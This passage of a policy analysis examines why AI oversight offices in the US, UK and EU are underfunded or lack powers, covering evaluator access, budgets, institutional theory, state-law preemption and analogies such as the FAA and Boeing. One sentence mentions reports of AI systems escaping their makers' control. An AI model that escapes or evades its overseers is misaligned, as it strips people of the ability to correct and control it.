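The card included only one outside evaluation of biological capability, by SecureBio. In April the US centre had run such tests with government partners, who presumably knew things about weapons that a non-profit does not. If the centre repeated them for GPT-5.6, no results were made public. Private evaluators can replace much of a government's work on hacking or software, but they are a weaker substitute where the most useful evidence is classified.

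In the autumn some evaluators began working inside the companies. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six METR staff had much the same access as Anthropic employees. Anthropic may require narrow redactions but cannot veto their reports. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and weaker rights to publish. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. All four can publish independently within the agreed scope of their work, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

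These agreements are valuable because someone who works inside a company can see internal records and ask staff what happened, instead of relying on a few weeks with a test version. METR's staff at Anthropic also have more freedom to publish than the US centre had that autumn. But a company can end these agreements, and readers cannot easily tell whether a redaction protects a trade secret or hides an embarrassing result.

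In September, before either announcement, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) criticised safety claims for depending on companies' own tests or on evaluators that companies had chosen. It proposed a federal clearinghouse that would accredit evaluators, collect fees from participating companies and assign an evaluator to each audit. Under the new agreements, Anthropic and OpenAI still choose their evaluators, so the problem remains. Both chose METR, so a lot depends on one small organisation.

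After the June controls, Anthropic also promised the US government earlier access to important models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside government testers, and a "significant compute allocation" for their research. This could be worth a lot to a centre with about $15 million that year, but the centre would then rely on Anthropic for some of the resources it needs to test Anthropic's models. It would be safer for Congress to fund the centre's computing, even if the money bought less.

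### Money, access and influence

More money probably helped Britain test more models in more ways. The UK institute's published results for GPT-5.6 include success rates, comparisons with earlier models and warnings about their limits, whereas the US centre's public findings on GPT-5.5 are only a few sentences long. But the centre still tested both GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 on its small budget. With $84 million, it could have given the president's advisers a faster and more thorough report in June, though they could still have ignored it.

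Better-funded offices did not consistently get better access to models. The US centre had an unusually open version of GPT-5.5, while the much richer UK institute did not get access to Mythos 5.1. CISA waited weeks for a model that large technology companies were already using, and the EU body known to have been offered access was not the one that supervises such models. Developers' preferences and American policy seem to explain these differences better than budgets do. Legal powers like those the EU AI Office gained in August should help, but the Office did not have them that spring, when they were most needed.

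The UK institute clearly influenced OpenAI, which changed its safeguards after each round of attacks, but there is no sign that the institute could have stopped the release. The US centre apparently had little say in the export controls, even though its own department issued them. Publishing its findings might have helped the centre more than a larger staff. If it had been free to report within days whether eight other models could write the same exploit, the advisers would have had to answer that evidence in public.

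One case is not enough to tell how often governments ignore their testers. The White House already disliked Anthropic, so it might have treated another company differently, and the delay of GPT-5.6 is too poorly documented to settle the question. The British government had no comparable decision to make, so its willingness to listen was not tested in the same way. Most of the argument was also about hacking, where companies and private evaluators have plenty of expertise. If the next warning is about a biological weapon, officials may have to rely much more on the government's own testers.

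## Why do governments create offices they do not fund?

In 2026 the president and leading members of both parties on the House science committee wanted to give the US testing centre more money, yet in early December it still had about $10 million a year. Sociologists and political scientists have offered several explanations for weak offices, some of which don't assume bad intentions. For the US centre, slow budgeting and low priority fit the record better than a plan to reassure the public or cripple the office. The EU AI Office needs a separate explanation because it has powers but too few people. So does the UK institute, which has the staff but was given no powers.

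### Offices that look right

*Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) argues that organisations often adopt parts of their formal structure, such as departments, posts and programmes, because society expects them, whether or not they help with the work. A company may set up a safety department partly to avoid looking negligent. If investors, insurers and courts approve, the company finds it easier to raise money and survive, even if the department does little for safety.

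A structure that exists for appearance can get in the way of daily work, so managers keep the two apart. Meyer and Rowan called this decoupling. Managers leave the work to professionals, set vague goals and avoid information about results. In one of Meyer and Rowan's examples, hospitals try to ignore data on how many patients they cure. Outsiders such as governments and accrediting bodies often go along with this by accepting credentials at face value.

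Decoupling should be most common where results are hard to judge, as in schools and research units. AI testing is an obvious candidate, because few legislators can tell a good evaluation from a poor one. Meyer and Rowan thought that staff who believe in an organisation may quietly make it work despite its odd structure, so they did not regard decoupling as fraud or as always harmful. But their article is theoretical, and its examples do not show how often any of this happens.

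In *Looking Like a State*, Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews (2012) applied the idea to governments in developing countries, using the term "isomorphic mimicry" for copying the form, but not the function, of institutions that work elsewhere. After violent unrest in Solomon Islands in the early 2000s, an international mission provided a modern courthouse and jail that cost millions of dollars. Officials used the courthouse twice in its first year, while a backlog of 800 cases kept growing. In India, school enrolment rose after a national programme to improve schools began in 2001. But when researchers returned to rural schools in 2008, their preliminary finding was that 48% of teachers were absent, the same share as in 1996.

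Mimicry can last because aid agencies reward governments for adopting an approved form. The agencies then expect the new body to do difficult work before it is ready, which Pritchett and colleagues call "premature load bearing". When the body fails, it loses the political support it needs to improve.

This evidence is a weak guide to the United States, the United Kingdom or the EU, which already run many capable agencies and do not depend on aid. It applies better to the national authorities under the EU's AI Act, because the European Commission, like an aid agency, can check whether an authority exists much more easily than whether it has enough staff. But most countries missed the deadline for naming their authorities, and a government that mainly wanted to look compliant would have named one on time.

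### Offices that reassure the public

*Symbols and Political Quiescence* (1960), by the political scientist Murray Edelman, examines why the public often goes quiet about the regulation of business. It distinguishes people's interest in resources, such as money or freedom to act, from their interest in symbols that a threat is under control. A company will notice whether a new regulator takes its money or restricts what it does, but a worried citizen can't easily check what the regulator does and may be satisfied to hear that somebody is in charge.

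Edelman later gave the example of public utilities, arguing in *The State as a Provider of Symbolic Outputs* (1973) that regulation did little to lower their rates, but that people believed the rates would be higher without it. If he was right, a regulator can remain popular for decades without achieving much, because nobody sees what would have happened without it.

This theory is easy to apply too freely. In December 2010, when Elizabeth Warren was setting up the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a blogger in Econlib's *A Must Read* (2010) dismissed her as a provider of what Edelman would call "symbolic reassurance". The bureau proved to be more than a symbol. It opened the following year and went on to win billions of dollars for consumers.

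Politicians can also use an announcement to reassure people without intending to deceive them. *Symbolic Policy*, a study of government responses to Covid-19 in Europe and terrorist attacks in France, says that all politicians use symbols, "whether consciously or otherwise". A minister may sincerely want an office to succeed and also welcome the publicity when it opens.

The Super Intelligence Force is probably the best candidate for a symbolic body in AI policy. Trump announced it with no public budget or staff, soon after reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control. But it was only two months old in early December 2026, so its newness may explain why it had neither.

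### Weakness that opponents build in

An office may be weak because people who never wanted it helped design it, as Terry Moe argued in *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure* (1989), a chapter about American agencies. Graduate students' notes on the chapter, archived as Wikisum's *Moe*, quote his view that "Opponents want structures that work against effective performance."

Moe argues that supporters of a new agency usually have to compromise to get it approved. Opponents then ask for things that sound reasonable, such as a right to present evidence and appeal, more political control over appointments, or a duty to justify decisions with "objective" assessments. Each gives them another way to delay the agency or change its course.

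The agency's supporters are partly responsible for its weakness. They may lose the next election, so they write detailed rules to stop a hostile government from redirecting the agency, but those rules also make it slower and clumsier. Presidents then add their own controls. In Moe's example, the federal workplace safety agency (OSHA), labour insisted on awkward mechanisms to force the agency to act, while business obtained a fragmented structure.

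The same political obstacles can later protect an agency. Moe explained in *Power and Political Institutions* (2005) that blocking new legislation in the American system is much easier than passing it. An agency established by statute can therefore survive after the coalition that created it breaks up. The US centre never had this protection, because it was created by executive action. Officials could rename it, replace its director and stop its reports without a vote in Congress.

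Moe's theory fits the making of the EU's AI Act better than the founding of the US centre, because opponents of strict rules took part in negotiating the Act. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy argued for self-regulation through codes of conduct instead of binding rules for general-purpose models. Some parts of the final law look like concessions to that position. The law delayed enforcement until a year after companies' duties began, and it lets companies show that they comply by following a voluntary code.

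These features may also have innocent explanations. Companies need time to prepare for a complicated law, and a regulator may learn something from talking to them before it acts. The Commission also ended up with strong powers, including large fines and recalls, so if opponents wanted a regulator with weak powers, they mostly failed.

### Shortfalls that nobody plans

Governments also pass rules faster than they hire people to carry them out. In *Conclusion*, the last chapter of a book on overloaded public agencies, Knill, Steinebach and Zink (2025) report that the average stock of environmental policies in six countries grew by 662% between 1976 and 2020, or about 4.7% a year. Social policies grew by 28.3% over the same period. The resources of the agencies responsible for these policies stayed flat at best, and in many cases fell.

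A count of policies is only a rough measure of work, because one new rule may need a hundred inspectors and another may need none, so the 662% increase does not mean that each official had more than seven times as much to do. But even a much smaller increase in work would be hard to absorb with the same staff. Agencies respond with what Knill and colleagues call "policy triage", putting some tasks first and delaying or abandoning others. Officials know that they have stopped doing part of their job, but outsiders may see no general breakdown.

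Democracies have a persistent incentive to do this because voters want action on each new problem and passing a policy is a visible response. Adam, Hurka and colleagues warn in *Policy Accumulation and the Democratic Responsiveness Trap* that the resulting backlog and selective enforcement leave citizens frustrated with democratic policymaking. Knill found policies accumulating in all 25 countries he examined for a later project, according to the European Research Council's *When policies pile up*.

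The gap between rules and resources is wider in some countries than in others. Knill and colleagues think much depends on whether the people who make a policy are also responsible for carrying it out. If they are not, they can take credit for the law and blame the agency when the law fails. In Portugal and Italy, ministries often give environmental agencies new work without enough money or staff. In Denmark, the environment agency's formal procedures require policymakers to check whether a new rule is feasible before adopting it.

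The AI Act has the weakness that Knill and colleagues describe, because EU legislators gave national authorities duties and left national governments to find the money. California's SB 53 likewise assigns AI incident reports to an emergency agency without appropriating money for the work. Denmark's good habits in environmental policy evidently did not carry over to the AI Act, since it had not finished setting up its AI oversight a year after the deadline.

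Ordinary budget procedures can widen the gap even when everyone supports the office. The US Congress separates authorization from appropriation, so members of the House science committee can support the testing centre without taking money from other programmes, while the appropriators have to find the money somewhere.

The yearly budget cycle adds a long delay. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, after the White House had prepared its fiscal 2027 request and five weeks before the House Appropriations Committee approved its bill for that year. If officials waited for the next regular request to seek money in response, the centre would receive it in October 2027 at the earliest, 18 months after the announcement. Congress can act faster by adding money to a bill already under discussion, but somebody has to persuade it to.

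The EU's budget is even less flexible. EU governments set spending ceilings for seven years at a time and agreed the current ones in 2020, more than three years before the AI Office started work. The Commission can move money and posts within those ceilings, but another department usually has to give them up. The pay scales and citizenship rule for EU staff also keep AI experts out, though they are much older than the Office and nobody designed them for that purpose.

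Finally, legislators may not know how much money an office needs. Published estimates of the US centre's yearly needs run from $26 million for a minimal programme to $155 million for a much larger body, and the cost of testing AI agents is changing quickly. This uncertainty might reasonably make a committee hesitate between $50 million and $100 million, but it is a poor reason for leaving the appropriation at $10 million, which is less than half the lowest estimate.

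Congress also had money for other projects. In fiscal 2026 it gave 66 times as much to members' local projects at NIST as to the centre. Slow procedures can explain why an increase takes a year or two, but three equal appropriations in a row suggest that the people who controlled the money had other priorities. The British government added money despite its own procedures. It fixed its institute's budget for several years in June 2025, then promised another £120 million 16 months later.

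### How well the explanations fit

The table compares each explanation with the record of the three offices up to early December 2026.

| Explanation | What it predicts | US centre | EU AI Office | UK institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looking right | Name and structure matter more than results; few outside checks | Partly: three names for similar work, but legislators want results | Poor fit: it uses its powers | Poor fit: it publishes results and mistakes |
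| Reassuring the public | Flat money and few complaints from sponsors | Partly: flat money, many complaints | Poor fit: more posts planned | Poor fit: large budget, recently increased |
| Design by opponents | Missing powers | Powers missing, but no founding bargain in Congress | Poor fit: strong powers | Powers missing, but ministers defend this |
| Rules outgrow capacity | Duties grow faster than staff | Good fit | Good fit | Poor fit: many staff, no law to enforce |
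| Budget and hiring procedures | Sponsors seek more and meet obstacles | Good fit for 2026 | Good fit for hiring | Poor fit: the government found more money |

The complaints are the main reason to doubt that the US centre was meant only as a symbol. Representative Jay Obernolte, for example, tried to raise the ceiling in his own bill to $100 million. That may be weak evidence, because asking for money commits a politician to little, especially when a rule is likely to block the request. The president's request for $27 million is stronger evidence, because it would enlarge the centre while cutting the rest of NIST. People who wanted only a symbol would have had little reason to make that trade.

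None of this proves what the Biden administration wanted when it founded the centre in 2023. Budget procedures also do not explain the order to stop publishing model reports. Meyer and Rowan describe organisations that avoid information about their own results, but the centre published willingly until it was ordered to stop. Moe's point about structures that let politicians interfere in an agency is more useful. The centre was easy to silence because it had no statute, although there is no sign that anyone left it without one for that purpose.

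The EU AI Office is a fairly clear case of duties growing faster than staff. Legislators gave it strong powers, then added more work in May 2026, when it had only just reached the size planned two years earlier. This resembles premature load bearing, where a young office has to handle difficult cases while it is still learning. The office does not seem to exist only for show, since it sent information requests to dozens of companies within weeks of gaining its enforcement powers.

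The UK institute has the money and staff for its main tasks but no legal powers. Moe's theory predicts missing powers when an office's supporters have to bargain with opponents, but a British government with a majority can usually pass the law it wants. Ministers have said that they see no need for one in this case. They may believe that companies cooperate more willingly without compulsion, and may be reluctant to annoy companies whose investment they want. Private lobbying could also produce this result and leave little public trace.

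The theory of decoupling also fits the institute poorly. Meyer and Rowan expected organisations that depend on appearances to minimise inspection, but after the institute's hacking test went wrong in July 2026, it published an account of its mistakes and began arranging an outside review.

### Why a budget is poor evidence of motive

The same $10 million could come from a legislator who wants a cheap symbol, an opponent who wants a weak office, or a committee that repeats last year's number because nobody objects. A budget shows what the participants agreed to, but rarely what each of them wanted. A government also does not have a single motive. Within about two months in 2026, the Trump administration asked Congress for money to publish evaluations of frontier models and ordered the centre to stop publishing them. Different officials may have made the two decisions for unrelated reasons.

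When an office's sponsors don't complain about it, the reason is just as hard to determine. Before 2010, the US Minerals Management Service both oversaw offshore drilling and collected revenue from it. According to a Cato Institute review of a book by Christopher Carrigan, revenues kept rising and both Congress and the industry were satisfied until the huge oil spill that year. The agency did not exist for show, but Congress was getting the money it wanted and had little reason to look closely at safety. The review's sensible lesson from Carrigan's book is that no single answer explains every regulatory failure.

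Records of how officials made a decision, such as early drafts of a bill, the changes each side demanded and what supporters gave up to win more money, are better evidence of why an office is underfunded than the size of its budget. What happens once an obstacle disappears is also useful evidence. The final appropriations for fiscal 2027 will be a useful test for the US centre, because Congress now has a presidential request, published cost estimates and a year of serious AI incidents to consider. If the centre gets close to $27 million, slow procedures will have been a large part of the problem, but a fourth year at $10 million will be much harder to blame on procedure.

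## Does an underfunded office delay or replace a capable one?

A weak office may affect when, or whether, a country gets a capable one, meaning an office with enough of all six requirements to do its work. It might delay a capable office by making it look as if somebody is dealing with the problem, or it might take that office's place permanently. It might also become the capable office once it gets money and powers.

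An underfunded office can delay a capable one, mainly by reducing attention to the problem. A legislator asked about AI can point to the existing office, and few voters will ask how many people work there. If public concern fades before anyone notices that the office is understaffed, the next good opportunity to fix it may be years away.

Displacement lasts longer because the weak office, or the deal behind it, makes something better harder to establish. Legislators may agree to fund the office only if other regulators, such as the states, lose some of their powers. Opponents of a stronger body can argue that it would duplicate the existing one. Companies can also cite a weak office's tests as proof that the government has checked their models. Anthropic came close to this when it cited the US centre's approval of Fable 5's safeguards, but there is no sign that anyone has used that statement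 to argue against a stronger regulator.

A small office can grow into a capable one because its staff gain experience that takes time to acquire, even with more money. Staff at the US centre have negotiated access agreements, handled unreleased models and written tests. If Congress wanted a large testing office, they could train the recruits. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law and AI, told Transformer that long lulls in policy tend to end in short bursts of legislation. He thought that nothing might happen for a while, until "some scary thing happens" and many people want to strengthen the centre at once. If he is right, the main reason to keep a small office through the quiet years is to have it in place when legislators are ready to act.

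### An illustration with invented numbers

Nobody can observe the same country with and without its weak office. The United States founded its centre in 2023, and nobody can know whether Congress would otherwise have created a well-funded regulator in 2024 or the country would still have nothing. Comparing countries helps only a little, because governments that create these offices were probably already more worried about AI.

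An invented example shows how much depends on this unknown. Suppose a country without a weak office has a constant 20% chance each year of creating a capable one. The average wait is then five years (1 divided by 0.2). If having a weak office halves the yearly chance, the average wait rises to ten years, and if it doubles the chance, the wait falls to two and a half.

| Illustration: yearly chance of a capable office | Average wait | Chance of having one within three years |
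|---|---|---|
| 20% (no weak office) | 5 years | 49% |
| 10% (the weak office causes delay) | 10 years | 27% |
| 40% (the weak office helps) | 2.5 years | 78% |
| 10% for three years, then 40% | 4.5 years | 27% |
| 0% (displacement) | Never | 0% |

A weak office could also do harm at first and help later. Suppose it lowers the yearly chance of getting a capable office to 10% for three years, while politicians feel reassured, and then raises it to 40% because its staff have gained experience. The average wait is slightly shorter than it would be without the weak office, but the chance of getting a capable one within three years falls by almost half.

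Whether that is a good trade depends on when the country will need the capable office. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, thinks AI might have extremely serious effects on national security within ten years, and possibly within two. If the effects come within two years, the slow start matters much more than the average. Someone who expects several decades of gradual progress can be more patient. So people who agree about how weak offices behave could still disagree about whether to create one.

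### The US centre before and after Mythos

Congress gave the US centre $10 million a year for three years, and then several larger sums appeared within a few months in 2026. These look like the burst Bullock described, since Anthropic announced Mythos in April, but the president's request for $27 million came before Mythos. His advisers evidently wanted the centre to grow before anything had frightened them.

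Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, wrote that the hacking abilities of the AI model Mythos had persuaded her to support a broad AI bill with the Republican Jay Obernolte. Their draft would authorize $100 million a year for the centre. But three weeks later the House science committee approved a narrower bill with a ceiling of $20 million, less than the president had requested before Mythos.

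Both bills gave new duties to the existing centre, so their drafters did not have to create an agency or decide which department should house it. This is probably the best American evidence that an underfunded office can grow into a capable one. It is not very strong, because without the centre legislators could have proposed a new agency, and might have been more ambitious.

The centre's funding has not grown. The administration could have increased it without waiting for Congress by moving money from elsewhere in NIST. The Institute for Progress puts NIST's main research account at about $1.1 billion and says roughly 70% of it is flexible. Raising the centre's budget from $15 million to the $84 million the Institute for Progress recommends would have taken about 9% of that flexible money. Other agencies could also have lent staff or paid the centre for tests.

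By early December, eight months after Mythos, there was no public sign of a move on that scale, and the centre had less money than before because its two-year loan had run out. Although Congress had little time to change a budget, eight months is long enough for an administration to transfer people in an emergency. The centre may have been ready to grow, but nobody who could enlarge it treated doing so as urgent.

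### The bargain over state laws

The clearest risk of displacement in AI policy comes from the Great American AI Act, a draft that Obernolte and Trahan released for comment on 4 June 2026. It would give the centre much of what its supporters want, but it would also override ("preempt") some state AI laws for three years.

According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, the federal draft would authorize $100 million a year for the centre from 2027 to 2029. It would also let the centre collect fees and pay technical experts more than the ordinary federal pay scale allows. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish plans for dealing with catastrophic risks and report serious incidents to the centre, normally within 15 days. They would also have to hire private auditors licensed by the centre. Violations could cost up to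 $1 million a day.

In exchange, states could not enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. They could still enforce general laws and laws on the use of AI, and people could still bring ordinary lawsuits over harm. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) says the draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Federal rules would replace them, but state attorneys general could help enforce those rules. The draft would also override one other California law and part of another without creating equivalent federal duties. The first requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and the second requires companies to mark AI-generated images, audio and video.

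#### The case for building federal capacity now

Bullock makes a good case that if AI becomes dangerous enough to need serious regulation, the work will fall to the federal government, which has far more expertise and money than any state and is responsible for national security. He argues that the government can't build the capacity for this work in days or months, so it should start before an emergency.

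He also points to weaknesses in the state laws. Illinois requires audits of large developers but gives no agency explicit power to write detailed rules for them. The companies pay their auditors, so the auditors may compete to cause the least trouble. California requires safety plans but cannot require them to contain much, and xAI complies with a short, general one. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could set minimum standards for the plans, and the centre could take away an auditor's licence.

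#### The states would pay first

States would lose powers as soon as the bill became law, but the centre would have to wait for an appropriation, and until then it might have to license auditors and write rules on its old budget. The country would then have fewer state protections and a federal office that could not replace them. Licence fees might help, but the centre would need staff to set up the licensing system before it could collect any.

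Even the full $100 million might leave little for the centre's new tasks. The Institute for Progress estimates that the existing ones would cost $84 million, so $16 million would remain. That would pay for about 45 people at the institute's cost per employee, before overheads. This may be enough if the private auditors are good, because they would do most of the checking.

According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft would also end the centre's authorities three years after enactment. The EU AI Office needed about two years to reach its planned size. If the centre took as long, most of its new staff could arrive shortly before its powers expired. Trahan's office argues that the three-year limit on preemption would force Congress to stay involved. If Congress did nothing, the states would at least regain their powers, but the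 centre would lose its own at the same time.

Legislators could reduce the risk by delaying preemption until Congress has appropriated the centre's money, much as California made its public computing project depend on funding.

#### Objections from the states and their allies

More than 200 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the preemption proposal, MacKenzie reports in *Over 200 State Lawmakers Call on Congress to Oppose Great American AI*. In the letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), which campaigns for AI safeguards, they object that Congress would override state laws on AI development "without implementing a federal framework to replace current state protections". The objection is unfair on catastrophic risk, where some of the draft's rules copy California's law almost word for word, but much fairer on training data, discrimination and children's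 safety, where the draft would put little in place of the state laws.

It is unclear how many state laws would be preempted. Bullock notes that no existing preemption law uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so there is no firm precedent. He expects courts to consider what a state law does as well as what it says. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court ruled against a Californian ban on selling certain meat because the ban worked as an order to slaughterhouses, which federal law barred the state from giving. By the same reasoning, a state law about chatbots for children might be preempted if a company could comply only by changing how it trained its model.

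Bullock considers the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI so far, but "net-negative" as written. He worries most about losing the laws that states would otherwise pass between 2027 and 2029. States have found it much easier than Congress to pass AI laws, so if Congress did not improve the 2026 framework, nobody else could make up for its shortcomings.

A coalition letter, Check My Ads' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act*, adds that companies could benefit without winning in court, because a state attorney general with a limited budget might drop a case that meant years of argument over whether the law concerned "development". This is plausible, and preemption could therefore leave state enforcers unable to do work that is still legally theirs. The coalition also argues that Congress can pass the useful parts of the bill on their merits and "should not have to buy them"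 with a ban on state regulation.

Later events partly support the coalition. After this opposition, the draft's sponsors tried to pass parts of it separately, according to Transformer, and the science committee unanimously approved a bill to put the centre into law. Representative Scott Franklin, a Republican who supports the draft, was also seeking more money for the centre through the ordinary 2027 appropriations, according to the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026). So the centre can gain support without a deal over state laws. But the separate bill authorizes only a fifth as much money as the draft and does not settle who should regulate developers.

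Preemption could also cause delay by giving Congress less reason to act. IAPP's *A view from DC* suggests that the draft's appearance so soon after the Illinois legislature passed its frontier safety bill was probably no coincidence. If new state laws push Congress to write a national one, a three-year ban on many of them would weaken that pressure.

Companies would have more reason to bargain over the federal rules than to defend them. NetChoice, a technology industry group, supported the effort in general but told Roll Call that it wanted changes to the "aggressive auditing regime" and to the rules on sharing data. If negotiations weakened the audits but kept preemption, the states would give up the same powers in exchange for less federal oversight.

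Obernolte and Trahan had not introduced the draft by the middle of 2026, and Transformer judged that its preemption clause left it almost no chance of passing in that Congress. According to Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Democrats were due to control both chambers from January 2027. A later version may therefore have different terms. Serious legislators have drafted a proposal for this kind of displacement, but it has not happened yet.

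### Britain started with money

The UK institute, sometimes used as an example of a small team that became a capable office, began with £100 million. Its growth shows that generous early funding can attract good people, who then make the case for more money, but it provides very little evidence about whether an office can recover from years of underfunding.

The British case is more relevant to delay. Ministers defend the lack of a statute by citing the access that AI companies voluntarily give the institute, so a capable testing office may make a government less willing to create a regulator. But ministers might have avoided legislation anyway.

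Ireland's Data Protection Commission is a better example of an office that grew from a small budget, but its growth took most of a decade. The US centre also has no law like the EU's that requires the government to provide resources.

### What replaced the Office of Technology Assessment

With about 140 permanent staff and a budget of about $22 million, the Office of Technology Assessment was fairly capable when Congress closed it in 1995. The years since show whether the lack of an office creates pressure for a new one, and what happens when a smaller substitute appears.

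For several years Congress relied on its research service, its auditors and outside bodies such as the National Academies. In 2002 the auditors, now called the Government Accountability Office, ran a trial technology assessment on the use of fingerprints and other biometrics at borders. They continued to do assessments on a small scale, and in January 2019 they created a dedicated science and technology team. It started with about 50 people and planned to grow to as many as 140.

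A trial project grew into a team that could become as large as the old Office of Technology Assessment, though this took 17 years. But the team also seems to have taken the place of a revived office. In 2019 the House Appropriations Committee proposed $6 million to revive the office. Later that year the National Academy of Public Administration, in a review that Congress had requested, recommended strengthening the auditors and the research service instead. Congress did not revive the office, and the growing team had given opponents of a revival a sensible reason to reject it.

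How much was lost depends on whether the auditors' team does the work as well as the office did, which can't be judged from size alone. The office had a board of members from both parties and both chambers, which helped it choose subjects that Congress cared about. The auditors have a permanent budget process and a respected parent organisation, so their team may be harder to close.

Congress could have reopened the old office just by funding it, because its founding law stayed in force, but did not do so in the following 25 years. If supporters of the US AI centre won a statute for it, that would not guarantee funding either.

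Like the AI centre, the office was small, technical and dependent on a legislature with other priorities. But it only advised Congress. It did not need companies to hand over unreleased products, and no state gave up any powers because of it. It is also a single case, and the new Republican majority of 1995 had its own reasons for cutting Congress's spending.

### Anti-corruption agencies

Many governments created anti-corruption agencies in the 1990s and 2000s, often with encouragement from aid donors, so researchers have many more cases to study than they do with AI offices. *Contextual Choices in Fighting Corruption* (2011), a report for Norway's aid agency by Alina Mungiu-Pippidi and colleagues, compared countries statistically and found that those with a dedicated agency had not made significantly more progress against corruption than those without one.

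This is some evidence that creating an office achieves little by itself. But countries with serious corruption have more reason to create an agency, which makes agencies look less effective than they are. The usual measures of corruption are also based on people's beliefs, which may change slowly. Comparing countries with and without an agency treats very different agencies as the same. Hong Kong's commission has more than 1,200 staff for about seven million people, while some other countries' agencies have a few dozen.

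The finding also doesn't show whether a weak agency makes a capable one more or less likely, because it concerns only whether agencies reduce corruption. To answer that question, researchers would have to follow countries that began with a weak agency and similar countries that began with none, and record how long each took to get a capable one.

Individual histories address that question more directly, but they support different answers. Before 1974, Hong Kong's police investigated corruption, including their own. In 1973 Peter Godber, a senior officer under investigation, fled to Britain, which angered the public. Within a year the government had replaced the police's weak anti-corruption office, which had lasted for decades, with an independent commission. This fits the view that weak offices delay capable ones, but also suggests that a scandal can end the delay quickly.

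Indonesia's anti-corruption commission began work in 2003 and became strong enough to put ministers and members of parliament in prison. In 2019 parliament changed the law to make the commission's staff civil servants and place a supervisory board over the commission. Two years later more than 50 employees lost their jobs after failing a civics test. An office can become capable and then weak again.

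Like anti-corruption agencies, AI offices oversee powerful organisations that may influence their budgets, and they need some protection from politicians. But anti-corruption investigators often pursue the politicians who fund them, which gives those politicians a much stronger motive to weaken the agency. An AI office is more likely to suffer from neglect or company pressure. AI also changes faster than corruption does, so a ten-year delay would probably do more damage.

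### Boeing's employees and the 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let employees of aircraft manufacturers carry out some safety checks on its behalf. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software reacted to a faulty sensor by repeatedly pushing the aircraft's nose down.

The FAA delegated more and more of the work to Boeing while certifying the aircraft. According to the Transportation Department's inspector general, the agency first delegated 28 of 87 certification plans (32%) to the company, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91 (87%). Fewer than 50 FAA officials oversaw about 1,500 Boeing employees who did delegated work.

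In March 2019 Daniel Elwell, acting head of the US Federal Aviation Administration, told senators that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the work it delegates to companies. This shows how companies can displace a capable public office without anyone choosing that outcome. Once an agency has relied on them for long enough, taking the work back looks absurdly expensive, and a fully capable office is no longer a realistic option.

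It is less clear how much the shortage of officials contributed to the crashes. Boeing made the software more powerful during development without properly informing the officials who needed to know, so a larger team might also have missed the change. In September 2020 the House transportation committee blamed both Boeing's concealment and the agency's poor oversight. American airlines had very few passenger deaths in the decade before 2018 under the same general system of delegation. Delegation can evidently work for a long time if officials understand the design well enough to ask about the dangerous parts.

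Congress reacted with a law in December 2020, 21 months after the second crash. It required the agency to approve the company employees who do delegated safety work, and authorized money for more technical staff. The law improved the existing arrangement but did not end delegation, and the question of whether the government should do more of the work itself was mostly closed.

The Boeing case most resembles the private audits in the Great American AI Act. Developers would choose and hire the auditors, and a small federal office would supervise them. The auditors should be more independent than Boeing's own employees, because they would be separate organisations that could lose their licences. But Bullock points out that a developer that hired an auditor and opened its records might not have to act on the auditor's advice. Trahan's office has shown some willingness to fix this. The FAA must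 approve an aircraft before it can carry passengers, but the draft does not require the centre's approval before a release.

Aviation officials also have decades of accident records and detailed standards, while AI testers still disagree about how to measure a jailbreak. A small AI office would therefore find it harder to notice a bad audit than the FAA would to notice a bad aircraft test. But AI has no large public certification system to lose, so in the US centre's case a licensed auditor would often replace a company's own judgment rather than a government inspection.

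### Which answer fits best

Nobody knows what the American and British governments would have done without these offices, so it is hard to show that weak offices cause delay. People who think they do can point to three flat American budgets, and to British ministers who cite a successful institute when they decline to legislate. The flat budgets show that the US centre did not grow, but Congress might not have built anything better without it.

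The argument that a weak office can take the place of a capable one rests more on specific arrangements than on the weak office merely existing. The FAA's reliance on Boeing made full public certification look unaffordable, and the auditors' technology team made the old congressional office look unnecessary. The Great American AI Act would go further by stopping some states from acting while the federal office was still short of money. It is the most worrying of these examples because states would lose powers immediately, and that loss is easy to foresee.

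Offices in other fields have become more capable, but slowly. A trial project took 17 years to lead to a dedicated technology team in Congress, and Ireland's data protection commission took most of a decade to become a serious regulator. Hong Kong moved much faster after a scandal, but it did so by replacing the old unit. The US AI centre has attracted better proposals, which suggest that it might grow, but without any additional appropriation there is too little evidence to say that it is growing.

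On this evidence, it would be unwise to close a weak AI office in the hope of getting a better one. Congress went more than two decades without the Office of Technology Assessment before it had a dedicated team of similar ambition, so closing an office does not reliably create pressure to replace it. Closing the US centre would also scatter its few experienced testers, who would be hard to replace. That is a reason to keep the office, but a weak reason to give up other protections to save it, because state laws already in force are worth more than an authorization that Congress may never fund.

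## What gives an oversight office real capacity?

More money would let the US centre hire testers and buy computing power. But without changes in the law, officials could still order it to keep its findings secret, and a developer could still refuse to show it a model. Most of the proposals concern the US centre, because it lacks more of the six requirements than the UK institute or the EU AI Office does.

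| Remedy | What it mainly supplies | What would still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Larger appropriation or transfer | Money | Guaranteed access, authority, freedom to report |
| Fees on developers | Money | The same, unless the law links fees to access |
| Special pay and short postings | Skilled staff | A budget large enough to hire many of them |
| Statute like H.R. 9363 | A settled task and some influence | Compulsory access, protected publication |
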